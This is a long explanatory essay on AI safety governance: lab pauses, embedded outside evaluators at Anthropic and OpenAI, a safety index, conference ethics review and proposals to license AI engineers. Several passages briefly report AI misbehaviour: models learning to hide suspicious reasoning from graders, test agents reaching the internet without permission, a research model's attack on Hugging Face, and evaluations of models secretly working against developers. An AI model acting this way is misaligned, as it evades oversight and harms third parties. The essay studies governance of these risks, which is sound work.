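Anthropic says it has slowed down too. It delayed a training run and, in 2026, moved product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move gives safety work more people and shows that the company will give up some product development, but reassigning product engineers doesn't by itself make them security experts.

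The pauses are evidence that an AI developer can stop even when it has a close competitor. OpenAI stopped while Anthropic was close behind it. However, OpenAI had just attacked another company, and continuing might have harmed it more than a two-week delay. The pauses were also short by the standards of other industries. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, American regulators grounded the model for 20 months, and they, rather than Boeing, decided when it could fly again.

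Companies that decide for themselves when to resume need some standard to meet. On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, which include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity. OpenAI also recommended hiding a model's written reasoning from the software that grades the model. If the grader punished suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down, and the people monitoring it would lose a valuable warning.

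In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI was introducing them and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it accepted that this would slow its releases.

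Safety cases are a real change in what developers expect of themselves. Writing one forces a team to discover what it doesn't know before a training run, when finding out is least disruptive. It helps with lack of authority only if a reviewer can reject the argument and stop the run. If the reviewer works for the people who want to start the run, the team may produce a well-organised argument that it is safe even when it isn't.

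### Asking everyone to slow down

If one company pauses, its rivals can keep going. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all of these statements came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

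These conditions have a reasonable basis, because a joint pause would remove the worry that stopping alone leaves the field to more reckless rivals. It is also the only measure here directly aimed at the incentives to race. But if every lab promises to pause only once all the others have, no lab will pause.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown. The first step in his plan, which Anthropic could take alone, was to give independent evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

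Later that month, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major labs signed a voluntary accord that President Trump presented at the White House. It encouraged each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and the accord is a form of self-policing.

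The accord helps somewhat, because a company will find it more embarrassing to break a public promise it made alongside its rivals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI now cites the accord as one reason for its outside assessments. But a signatory that expects others to cheat still has the same reason to cut corners. The accord also didn't specify who would pay the evaluators or how much they would see, and the companies have since largely decided both themselves.

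### Evaluators inside the labs

Developers had used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described their role as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them. These testers usually saw a finished or nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator can also look at how the company trained the model and ask the people who trained it what worried them.

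An outside reviewer with enough information can find faults in a company's safety claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February, on the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty people have in judging such things accurately.

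Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can remove information in narrow categories, but METR can object publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

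On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares their terms with METR's terms at Anthropic. It draws on Reuters' account and on thezvi's fuller description of OpenAI's agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
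| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with access to selected staff and materials |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed, though a second assessment may follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
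| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI has chosen capable organisations as evaluators and given them interesting problems, but most employees wouldn't recognise their access as employee-like. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams.

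If an engineer saw test agents reaching the internet without permission, as a team at OpenAI did in May 2026, and nobody followed it up, an evaluator with access to Slack might read about it the same afternoon. Under Apollo's agreement, an engineer not on the approved list would have to raise it knowing that OpenAI would soon be brought into the conversation. Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, though it could tell readers that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

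OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has a quarrel with OpenAI, but the difference between Altman's words and the agreements is clear without relying on his account.

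thezvi points out a less obvious gap. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator might therefore show that a monitor works perfectly without finding out that a team had switched it off, and the Hugging Face attack happened partly because OpenAI wasn't using safeguards it already had.

Some of Anthropic's evaluators are less independent than METR. Anthropic pays Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for evaluations, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the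 company's approval to publish.

Even an evaluator who takes no money from a lab depends on it for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on labs, but labs could still choose agreeable evaluators as long as they pick their own.

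Embedded evaluators probably do more than any other recent measure to address the labs' lack of knowledge, because they may notice what a lab's own staff have stopped noticing. If they can publish freely, they also change the lab's incentives, since a danger that will appear in a public report is harder to ignore. But they can't stop a launch. If they discover a serious danger, they can tell the company, argue about redactions and eventually tell the public, but the executives can still release the model the day after the discovery.

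### Report cards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has tried to compare the labs from outside. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas against a fixed standard, not against the other companies, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades secret.

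| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |

The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, got a D- or an F. Reviewers marked the leading labs down for weakening their earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Evidence collection ended before the pauses and the embedded evaluators, so a later edition might give some of the companies higher grades.

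Google DeepMind said an earlier edition of the index did not capture all of its safety work. This objection is fair, because reviewers can't credit a company for work it keeps secret, though the company could fix this by publishing more. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Answering it is one of the indicators, so xAI lost some marks for not replying. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A lab could reasonably disagree with the statement and still be careful with its models.

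The panel includes distinguished AI researchers, governance experts and a campaigner, but none of their published biographies mentions a career in aviation, nuclear power or medicine. David Robinson complained of much the same gap among his colleagues at OpenAI.

The grades are most useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that they don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The grades could improve the labs' incentives if customers or investors acted on them, but a company that gets an F can still release its next model.

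## Have machine learning's own research norms worked?

AI researchers care what other researchers think of them. A doctoral student usually needs papers at the leading conferences to get a good job, and those conferences can reject her work. Funders can also refuse her a grant. A research field can therefore set rules without any law, as long as the people who control publication and funding are willing to enforce them.

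Publication requirements have worked in medicine. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish new clinical trials unless the researchers had registered them in advance, which made it harder to hide a trial that went badly. Registrations rose sharply within months. The rule was easy to check, and researchers who broke it lost a publication they badly wanted. Machine learning's rules have mostly been harder to check and carried weaker penalties.

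### A paragraph on the consequences

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could say that it didn't apply to their work.

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers that the conference published. The statements averaged 169 words. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers. That difference is reasonable, because someone who proves a theorem may have no idea how it will be used.

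Ashurst and colleagues found that broader impact statements contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, but Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they examined 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some authors left out harms altogether or said there were none. In a separate survey of authors, just under half had spent less than an hour on the statement.

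The harms that authors did discuss were mostly familiar. Of the 300 statements, 24% dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, 19% with privacy, 10% with the environment and 6% with jobs. Across all the statements, the word "privacy" appeared twice as often as "safety". NeurIPS gave little guidance, and authors interpreted the task very differently. Some considered only effects on their own technical field, and others only what might happen in the next six months.

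The requirement lasted one year, which wasn't long enough for good habits to develop. Some authors said in the survey that thinking about the question had been valuable, and 16% had asked someone else for help. But a bad statement had almost no consequences, so researchers with no interest in the question had no reason to do more than the minimum.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist covers ethics and social impact along with other matters such as reproducibility. Any discussion of harms now counts towards the page limit, so authors who include one have less room for their findings.

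NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist, but answering "No" to a question is not generally grounds for rejection, according to the checklist's instructions (reproduced in *FormCoach*, 2025). *ModHiFi* (2025), a paper on modifying AI models, answered "No" when asked whether it discussed the work's effects on society, explaining that the work was "foundational research" with no particular application. The rules allow this answer, and the explanation may well be true, but much of the research behind today's chatbots would have fitted the same description when it came out.

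### Ethics reviewers

NeurIPS also has an ethics review. If a technical reviewer flags a paper, specialists in ethics read it and advise the authors and the people deciding whether to accept it. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues reported the results of the first large-scale attempt in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight teams did. It rejected one paper from its main track on ethical grounds.

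Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. The single rejection in more than 9,000 papers is weaker evidence that the review failed, because the organisers wanted to educate authors and most machine learning papers are probably harmless.

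Some reviewers flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, which the organisers later found with a keyword search. In about a quarter of the cases where two of the specialists reviewed the same paper, they disagreed on whether it raised any ethical issue.

The following year, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 419 flagged papers in the main track, 103 of which had no apparent problem. False alarms were more common in the separate track for papers on new datasets, where only 31 of the 81 flagged papers turned out to have ethical problems. Four of those 31 had problems serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, conditionally accepted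 five papers on ethical grounds in 2023. NeurIPS had no shortage of volunteers for ethics review that year. Chen, Mackey and Poland report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* that 396 people signed up.

The table lists the latest rules, drawn from the NeurIPS handbook (2026), the *Research Ethics* policy of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the ICLR author guidelines.

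| Conference | What authors must do | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Follow a code of ethics and complete the checklist | A separate section on broader impacts |
| ICML 2026 | Make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with the work | Comprehensive treatment of speculative risks from general-purpose methods |
| ICLR 2027 | Read, follow and acknowledge a code of ethics | An ethics statement, which is optional |

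NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it says authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. But NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the main reviewers and chairs alone decide what to accept, and that they reject papers for gross ethical violations only in rare situations. ICLR planned to review its code every year at first, but the code still lists its last review as August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

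### What authors do after a flag

Ethics review could still be useful if authors improved their research in response. Researchers can check this at ICLR because it publishes rejected papers with their reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged between 2022 and 2026 and that appeared elsewhere after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. They compared the two versions of each paper.

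In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the ethical concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 papers, or 17%, showed a relevant change to the methods or procedures, such as removing people's identities from the data or adding a safety test.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The researchers invited 25 authors to interviews, but only three agreed. One said that peer review was "mostly to filter out papers".

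Some of the flags must have been mistaken, so the 17% figure is a little too low. If a quarter of them had no basis, as in the main track at NeurIPS in 2022, about 335 of the papers needed changes, and 23% of those were changed. The study also misses researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, or who planned their work more carefully to avoid one. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have made their changes for reasons unrelated to the flags.

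Nishi and colleagues want conferences to make authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer could then check the concern without telling the main reviewers, so a mistaken flag wouldn't count against the paper twice. Authors could no longer avoid a valid objection by submitting to another conference, which would give the rule some of the force of the medical journals' rule on clinical trials.

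### Review before the money arrives

Conference reviewers see a paper after its authors have collected the data and built the system, when both are hard to change. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), which Jan Leike co-wrote, compared the NeurIPS statement with other kinds of ethics oversight and classed its timing as "late".

Universities review some research before it begins, but mainly to protect the people who take part in it. Under American rules, their review boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Many boards therefore decline to review AI projects that don't directly involve human subjects.

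Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review after its first year. Researchers seeking a grant from a large AI institute had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. After the institute chose the projects it wanted to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each project's statement and could ask for changes. The institute released no money until the process was complete.

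One team wanted to build AI tutors and train them to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel realised that a tutor could score well by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity to prevent this, and to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. Flaws like this are easier to fix before anyone has written the software.

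Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After some discussion, the researchers committed to explaining the privacy features of their design in all their papers. That is better than nothing, but a company could still copy the sensor and leave out the privacy features.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six teams applying for large grants and from 10 of the 35 applying for small ones, and it eventually supported every project. In a survey of the researchers leading the smaller projects, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

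The 58% figure is self-reported. Only 23 of the 35 project leaders responded, and if the review influenced none of the others, the share would fall to about 38%. An "influence" could be anything from a new dataset to an extra meeting. Bernstein and colleagues didn't measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Nobody compared the finished projects with similar ones that had no review, so the study is better evidence that researchers will accept the process than that it makes their work safer.

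### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI tried to set a different kind of norm in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It held back the training data and the larger versions, including the full model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

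OpenAI released the larger versions in stages over the next nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and gave this as one reason for publishing the full model.

When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that they couldn't check or build on work they couldn't see. GPT-2 looks harmless now, but OpenAI had to decide without that hindsight. The lack of misuse doesn't settle the argument, since it could mean that the danger was never serious or that the delay gave people time to prepare.

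The delay was also partly out of OpenAI's control. In August 2019 two researchers at Brown University released their own version of the full-sized model before OpenAI released the original. A developer that holds back a model gains only the time it takes others to leak it or build a similar one. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

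OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own computers and selling access to it. This let the company cut off customers who misused the model, but it also protected a valuable product, so outsiders could no longer tell how much of the secrecy was for safety. Holding back a model became an ordinary business practice. Developers of the most capable models did not generally adopt the more unusual part of the GPT-2 experiment, in which OpenAI gave outsiders time to study the risks and then published everything it had built except the data.

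*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested having a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings. The industry never set up such a board, and evaluators still had the same fear in 2026.

### Why conferences have little hold on frontier models

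The longest impact statement at NeurIPS in 2020 was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It ran to 4,337 words, about 25 times the average, and examined misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The authors included Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and Sandhini Agarwal, and some of their colleagues had worked mainly on these questions. OpenAI had taken the requirement more seriously than almost anyone else. But it had started offering GPT-3 to customers that June, six months before the conference, so the reviewers had no say over the product.

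OpenAI published its own technical report on GPT-4 in 2023 and left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. Frontier developers still publish some research, though nobody has a good count of what they hold back. They now keep secret many of the details a reviewer would need. Even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic can't see the architecture of the company's models.

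Conferences had more influence over companies when company researchers wanted to publish. At NeurIPS in 2020, 6% of papers came from industry alone, and another 32% had authors from both companies and universities. Conferences have little influence over engineers whose salaries and reputations depend on products they aren't allowed to write about.

Peer review is also too slow to govern releases. Researchers who submitted papers to ICLR by 16 September 2026 were due to receive decisions on 9 December. Between those dates, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

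Even if companies submitted every model for review, the current rules would miss some of the most serious dangers. ICML's exemption for speculative uses of general-purpose methods makes sense for a student who has found a faster way to train neural networks. But a frontier model is itself general-purpose, and critics worry most about uses and behaviour its developers didn't foresee.

Research norms may still influence companies indirectly. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft and DeepMind cited the NeurIPS process as one reason for their own internal reviews, although Microsoft's research division had already set up an ethics review programme in 2013. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could copy Stanford's method by making new staff positions depend on an ethics review. At a frontier developer, it might work better to make computing time depend on the review, since no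 team can train a large model without it. But executives would control both the computing time and the review. The Stanford institute also kept the final say over its grants, but it had no competitive pressure to spend the money quickly.

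## Should AI engineers be licensed like doctors?

Under a professional licensing law, only people who meet set standards may do certain work, and they can lose that right for misconduct. Such a law could stop a researcher from building AI for a living, which a conference can't do by rejecting her paper. American states license doctors, lawyers, barbers and the engineers who design bridges, but nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that several countries don't regulate software development as a profession, and raises the question of "on whom" anyone could then impose ethical standards.

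### What a licence would involve

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma offers the fullest plan in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She wants the federal government to create a licensing board for AI engineers. States issue most American professional licences, but federal agencies already license pilots and nuclear reactor operators. AI products also cross state lines more easily than doctors do.

Under Sharma's proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence, and the board would decide which tasks require one. Sharma assumes that training a model would, but leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model would. The board could later create different grades of licence, much as nurse practitioners may now do some work that only doctors used to do. She would exempt academic researchers and open-source volunteers, whom she compares to scientists who study new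 treatments in a laboratory without practising medicine.

That exemption could leave a gap. If the board treated a company's internal research as science, the people running the research model behind the Hugging Face attack might not have needed a licence. Sharma wrote her article before the attack, and she told Gosier in October 2026 that she hadn't expected "rogue AI" to arrive so soon. The board could close the gap by requiring a licence for all work on models above a certain level of capability, whether or not anyone plans to sell them.

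Applicants would take an accredited degree with compulsory teaching in safety, security and ethics, then demonstrate their competence. Sharma doesn't design an examination, but she is more specific about the standards engineers would have to follow once licensed. She wants those standards to resemble psychiatry's diagnostic manual more than a page of principles. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public comments.

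AI engineers couldn't write a manual that slowly, because most of the models it covered would be obsolete before it came out. A rule about who may stop a dangerous test would last much longer than advice on how to test a particular kind of model.

Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and hold a hearing in serious cases. In medicine, the penalties range from fines and compulsory retraining to the loss of a licence. Professions can be lenient with their own members, so Sharma suggests giving enforcement to a separate body, such as the Federal Trade Commission. She would also fill the board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, along with members of the public.

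### Refusing an order

Licensing is most promising as a way to give engineers the authority to refuse their employers. Sharma points out that a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if this would force her to treat them negligently. In the same way, if the AI profession banned its members from publishing the most capable models, Meta couldn't order its engineers to publish one.

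Licensing would ease the social dilemma that Strümke and colleagues described, because a company couldn't easily replace an engineer who refused to do something negligent if any replacement who agreed would lose their licence. Sharma also expects companies to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to ask for negligent work.

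But a professional can safely refuse an order only if the profession's rules are clear. In the 1970s Grace Pierce, a doctor at an American drug company, objected to working on a diarrhoea medicine because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some people then suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after the company took her off the project, then sued, arguing that the work would have violated her Hippocratic oath. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court agreed that a company could not dismiss an employee for refusing to break a clear public policy, and that a professional code could sometimes express such a policy. But it ruled against Pierce, partly because the oath was too vague to forbid the research.

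An AI engineer who had sworn to do no harm might lose for the same reason. She would be much safer citing a rule against running agents with network access unless a monitor is working. The title of Sharma's article is a little misleading, because the detailed standards would protect engineers far better than the oath.

### What medicine had that AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published principles for ethical AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that such principles work in medicine because of conditions AI development lacks.

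Doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer may have no equivalent of a patient. If she builds a tool that helps a bank decide who gets a loan, the bank pays her, but the applicants have the most to lose.

Doctors also have a long professional history of arguing over what good practice requires and changing their rules after terrible abuses. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition. Hospitals have ethics committees, written policies and past cases to help staff apply a principle to a particular patient, while developers have few methods for applying principles that have been shown to work outside universities. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose her licence or be sued, whereas the main computing societies can only expel a member, who can still work as a developer.

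Mittelstadt doesn't oppose licensing. He calls it a "regulatory oddity" that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. He suggests starting with developers of riskier systems, such as facial recognition for the police. A licence would supply the accountability he finds missing, but it wouldn't give a bank and its loan applicants the same interests.

Sharma offers a partial answer from the history of medicine. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write. Surgeons who dropped instruments during operations kept using them without sterilising them again. After a wave of malpractice suits, doctors campaigned for compulsory licences, and medical schools introduced longer courses and difficult entrance exams. Medicine's high standards came partly from becoming a profession, so it would be unreasonable to expect AI engineers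 to have similar standards already.

However, medical knowledge was also growing. In 1840, a strict licensing board could have tested surgeons on everything their profession knew and still licensed men who operated with dirty hands, because hardly anyone understood how infection spread. Once scientists had discovered how germs cause infection, examiners could test surgeons on that too.

A licensing exam could test only some of what AI engineers need to know. An examiner could test whether candidates notice that all the healthy patients in a set of lung scans are children. She couldn't test them on controlling a superhuman AI, which Bengio says nobody yet knows how to do. A licence could even do harm if the public took it as proof that someone knew how to control such a system.

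### What would count as malpractice?

The jury in an ordinary negligence case decides whether someone took reasonable care, but in a traditional malpractice case it decides whether a professional followed the accepted practices of her field, known as customary care. Experts have to explain what those practices are, and the jury can't reject a practice because it seems unwise. A doctor can also defend herself by showing she followed a respectable minority view.

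Courts might be able to use this standard for AI engineers even while the engineers disagree on how to do their jobs. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that customary care is most useful when experts disagree, because no single rule could then be fair to all of them. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, would apply it to an occupation that meets three conditions: the work requires judgement because the science is uncertain, some bad results are unavoidable for the same reason, and society needs the service anyway. Surgery meets all three, and Choi thinks conventional software development does too.

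Choi is less sure about AI. Society didn't yet depend on it when he was writing, so it would matter less if the fear of lawsuits discouraged some developers. He also expects AI experts to agree on common standards more easily than software developers have. He thinks AI development leaves less to individual judgement, because the training process replaces most of the work a programmer would do by hand. This may be less true of frontier developers, who make many choices about what behaviour to reward.

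For now, Choi favours strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A reviewer for the law site Jotwell also preferred it in the near term. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, took a similar view of flying in 1938 because pilots couldn't yet control planes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, a crash could do great damage, and most people didn't need to fly. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi expects courts to use customary care where experts still disagree and ordinary negligence where they don't.

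Sharma reads Choi as doubting customary care for AI partly because the field lacks agreed standards, but that reading doesn't fit his argument very well. She says that American courts won't apply customary care to an unlicensed occupation, and she can cite supporting decisions from 1992 and 2014. Choi replies that courts developed malpractice law when medicine and law were still poorly organised, so a licence shouldn't be necessary. Sharma may be right about how courts would rule now, even if Choi is right that they shouldn't require a licence.

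Sharma finds customary care attractive partly because it would protect conscientious engineers from juries who don't understand their work. But it could also protect a whole industry that skips the same precaution, and competition makes such shared lapses more likely. If every frontier developer tested its models without monitoring them, an engineer who did so would be following custom.

Doctors may be starting to lose this protection. In 2024 the American Law Institute revised its standard for medical negligence to rely less on customary practice and more on whether the care was reasonable, according to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). The institute's standards don't bind courts, but judges often follow them.

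### Teams, borders and machine-written code

A doctor usually knows which patient she treated, but when an AI system hurts someone, investigators can rarely trace the harm to one person's decision. Mittelstadt observes that large teams in several countries often build an AI system together, and that nobody may understand all of it.

Sharma's answer is to hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests. Sharma takes this rule from a case about the 1981 collapse of walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the design he wasn't managing, because he assumed the engineer in charge of it would catch any mistakes. The disciplinary committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves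 a design is responsible for every part of it.

Requiring a licensed engineer to sign off on each release would be an improvement on release decisions where outsiders still don't know who approved them. An engineer who has to sign her own name, and could lose her career over it, will probably ask more questions. But nobody can yet check the safety of a large language model the way an engineer can recalculate the load on a steel rod. Signing could also make her a scapegoat. Mittelstadt warns that concentrating on the ethics of individuals diverts attention from the companies that employ them, so he wants ethical standards for organisations too.

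Professional licensing can work across national borders. American hospitals already send scans overnight to doctors abroad who hold American licences. A law could similarly require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in the United States, wherever the rest of the team works, but the law couldn't control models that people build and use elsewhere. Sharma told Gosier that America is unlikely to slow AI development unless its rivals do too, and a strict licensing system would face some of the same resistance.

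One reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog asked how a licensing board could control anything when people can download an open model made anywhere in the world. A board probably couldn't control what people did with the model. But volunteers can rarely afford to train a frontier model from scratch. The companies that can afford it have offices, employees and customers, so a government can find the engineers who built the model.

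Licensing would also be difficult to apply to code written by AI. American engineering boards let a licensed engineer approve an unlicensed assistant's drawings only if she supervised the work, and she can lose her licence if she didn't. An AI agent can write more code overnight than a person could read carefully in a week. Under the same rule, an engineer who approved it all in the morning would be guilty of misconduct, but checking it properly would use up much of the time the agent had saved. Companies would push hard for a weaker rule, such as letting a second AI check the code, and the board would then have to decide whether anyone had supervised the work.

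### Software engineers have been here before

Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, pointed out that people have debated licensing software engineers for decades. Responding to an earlier version of Sharma's article, he wrote that he could "see the appeal, but it never seemed feasible". He didn't explain his doubts about AI engineers at length, but the history of software licensing gives him some support.

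Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed this, and in 2000 it left a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society, partly because the project seemed to be leading towards licences. The ACM argued that software engineers did not yet have a settled body of knowledge to test, and that a licence would falsely assure the public that the holder's software was reliable.

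The organisation that writes America's engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013. It discontinued the exam in 2019, after fewer than 100 people had taken it. The exam's failure is weak evidence about whether a compulsory licence would work, because most programmers had no reason to sit a difficult exam that their employers didn't require.

Most American engineers have no licence, although Sharma describes licensing as normal in "every other form of engineering". State laws generally require one for engineers who offer their services to the public, such as those who design bridges, and exempt many who work on a manufacturer's own products. An AI law with a similar exemption would exclude nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers, wants states to phase out these exemptions where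 an engineer's work affects public safety. Its members would benefit from this change, but it is right that the exemptions leave a large gap in the model Sharma wants to copy.

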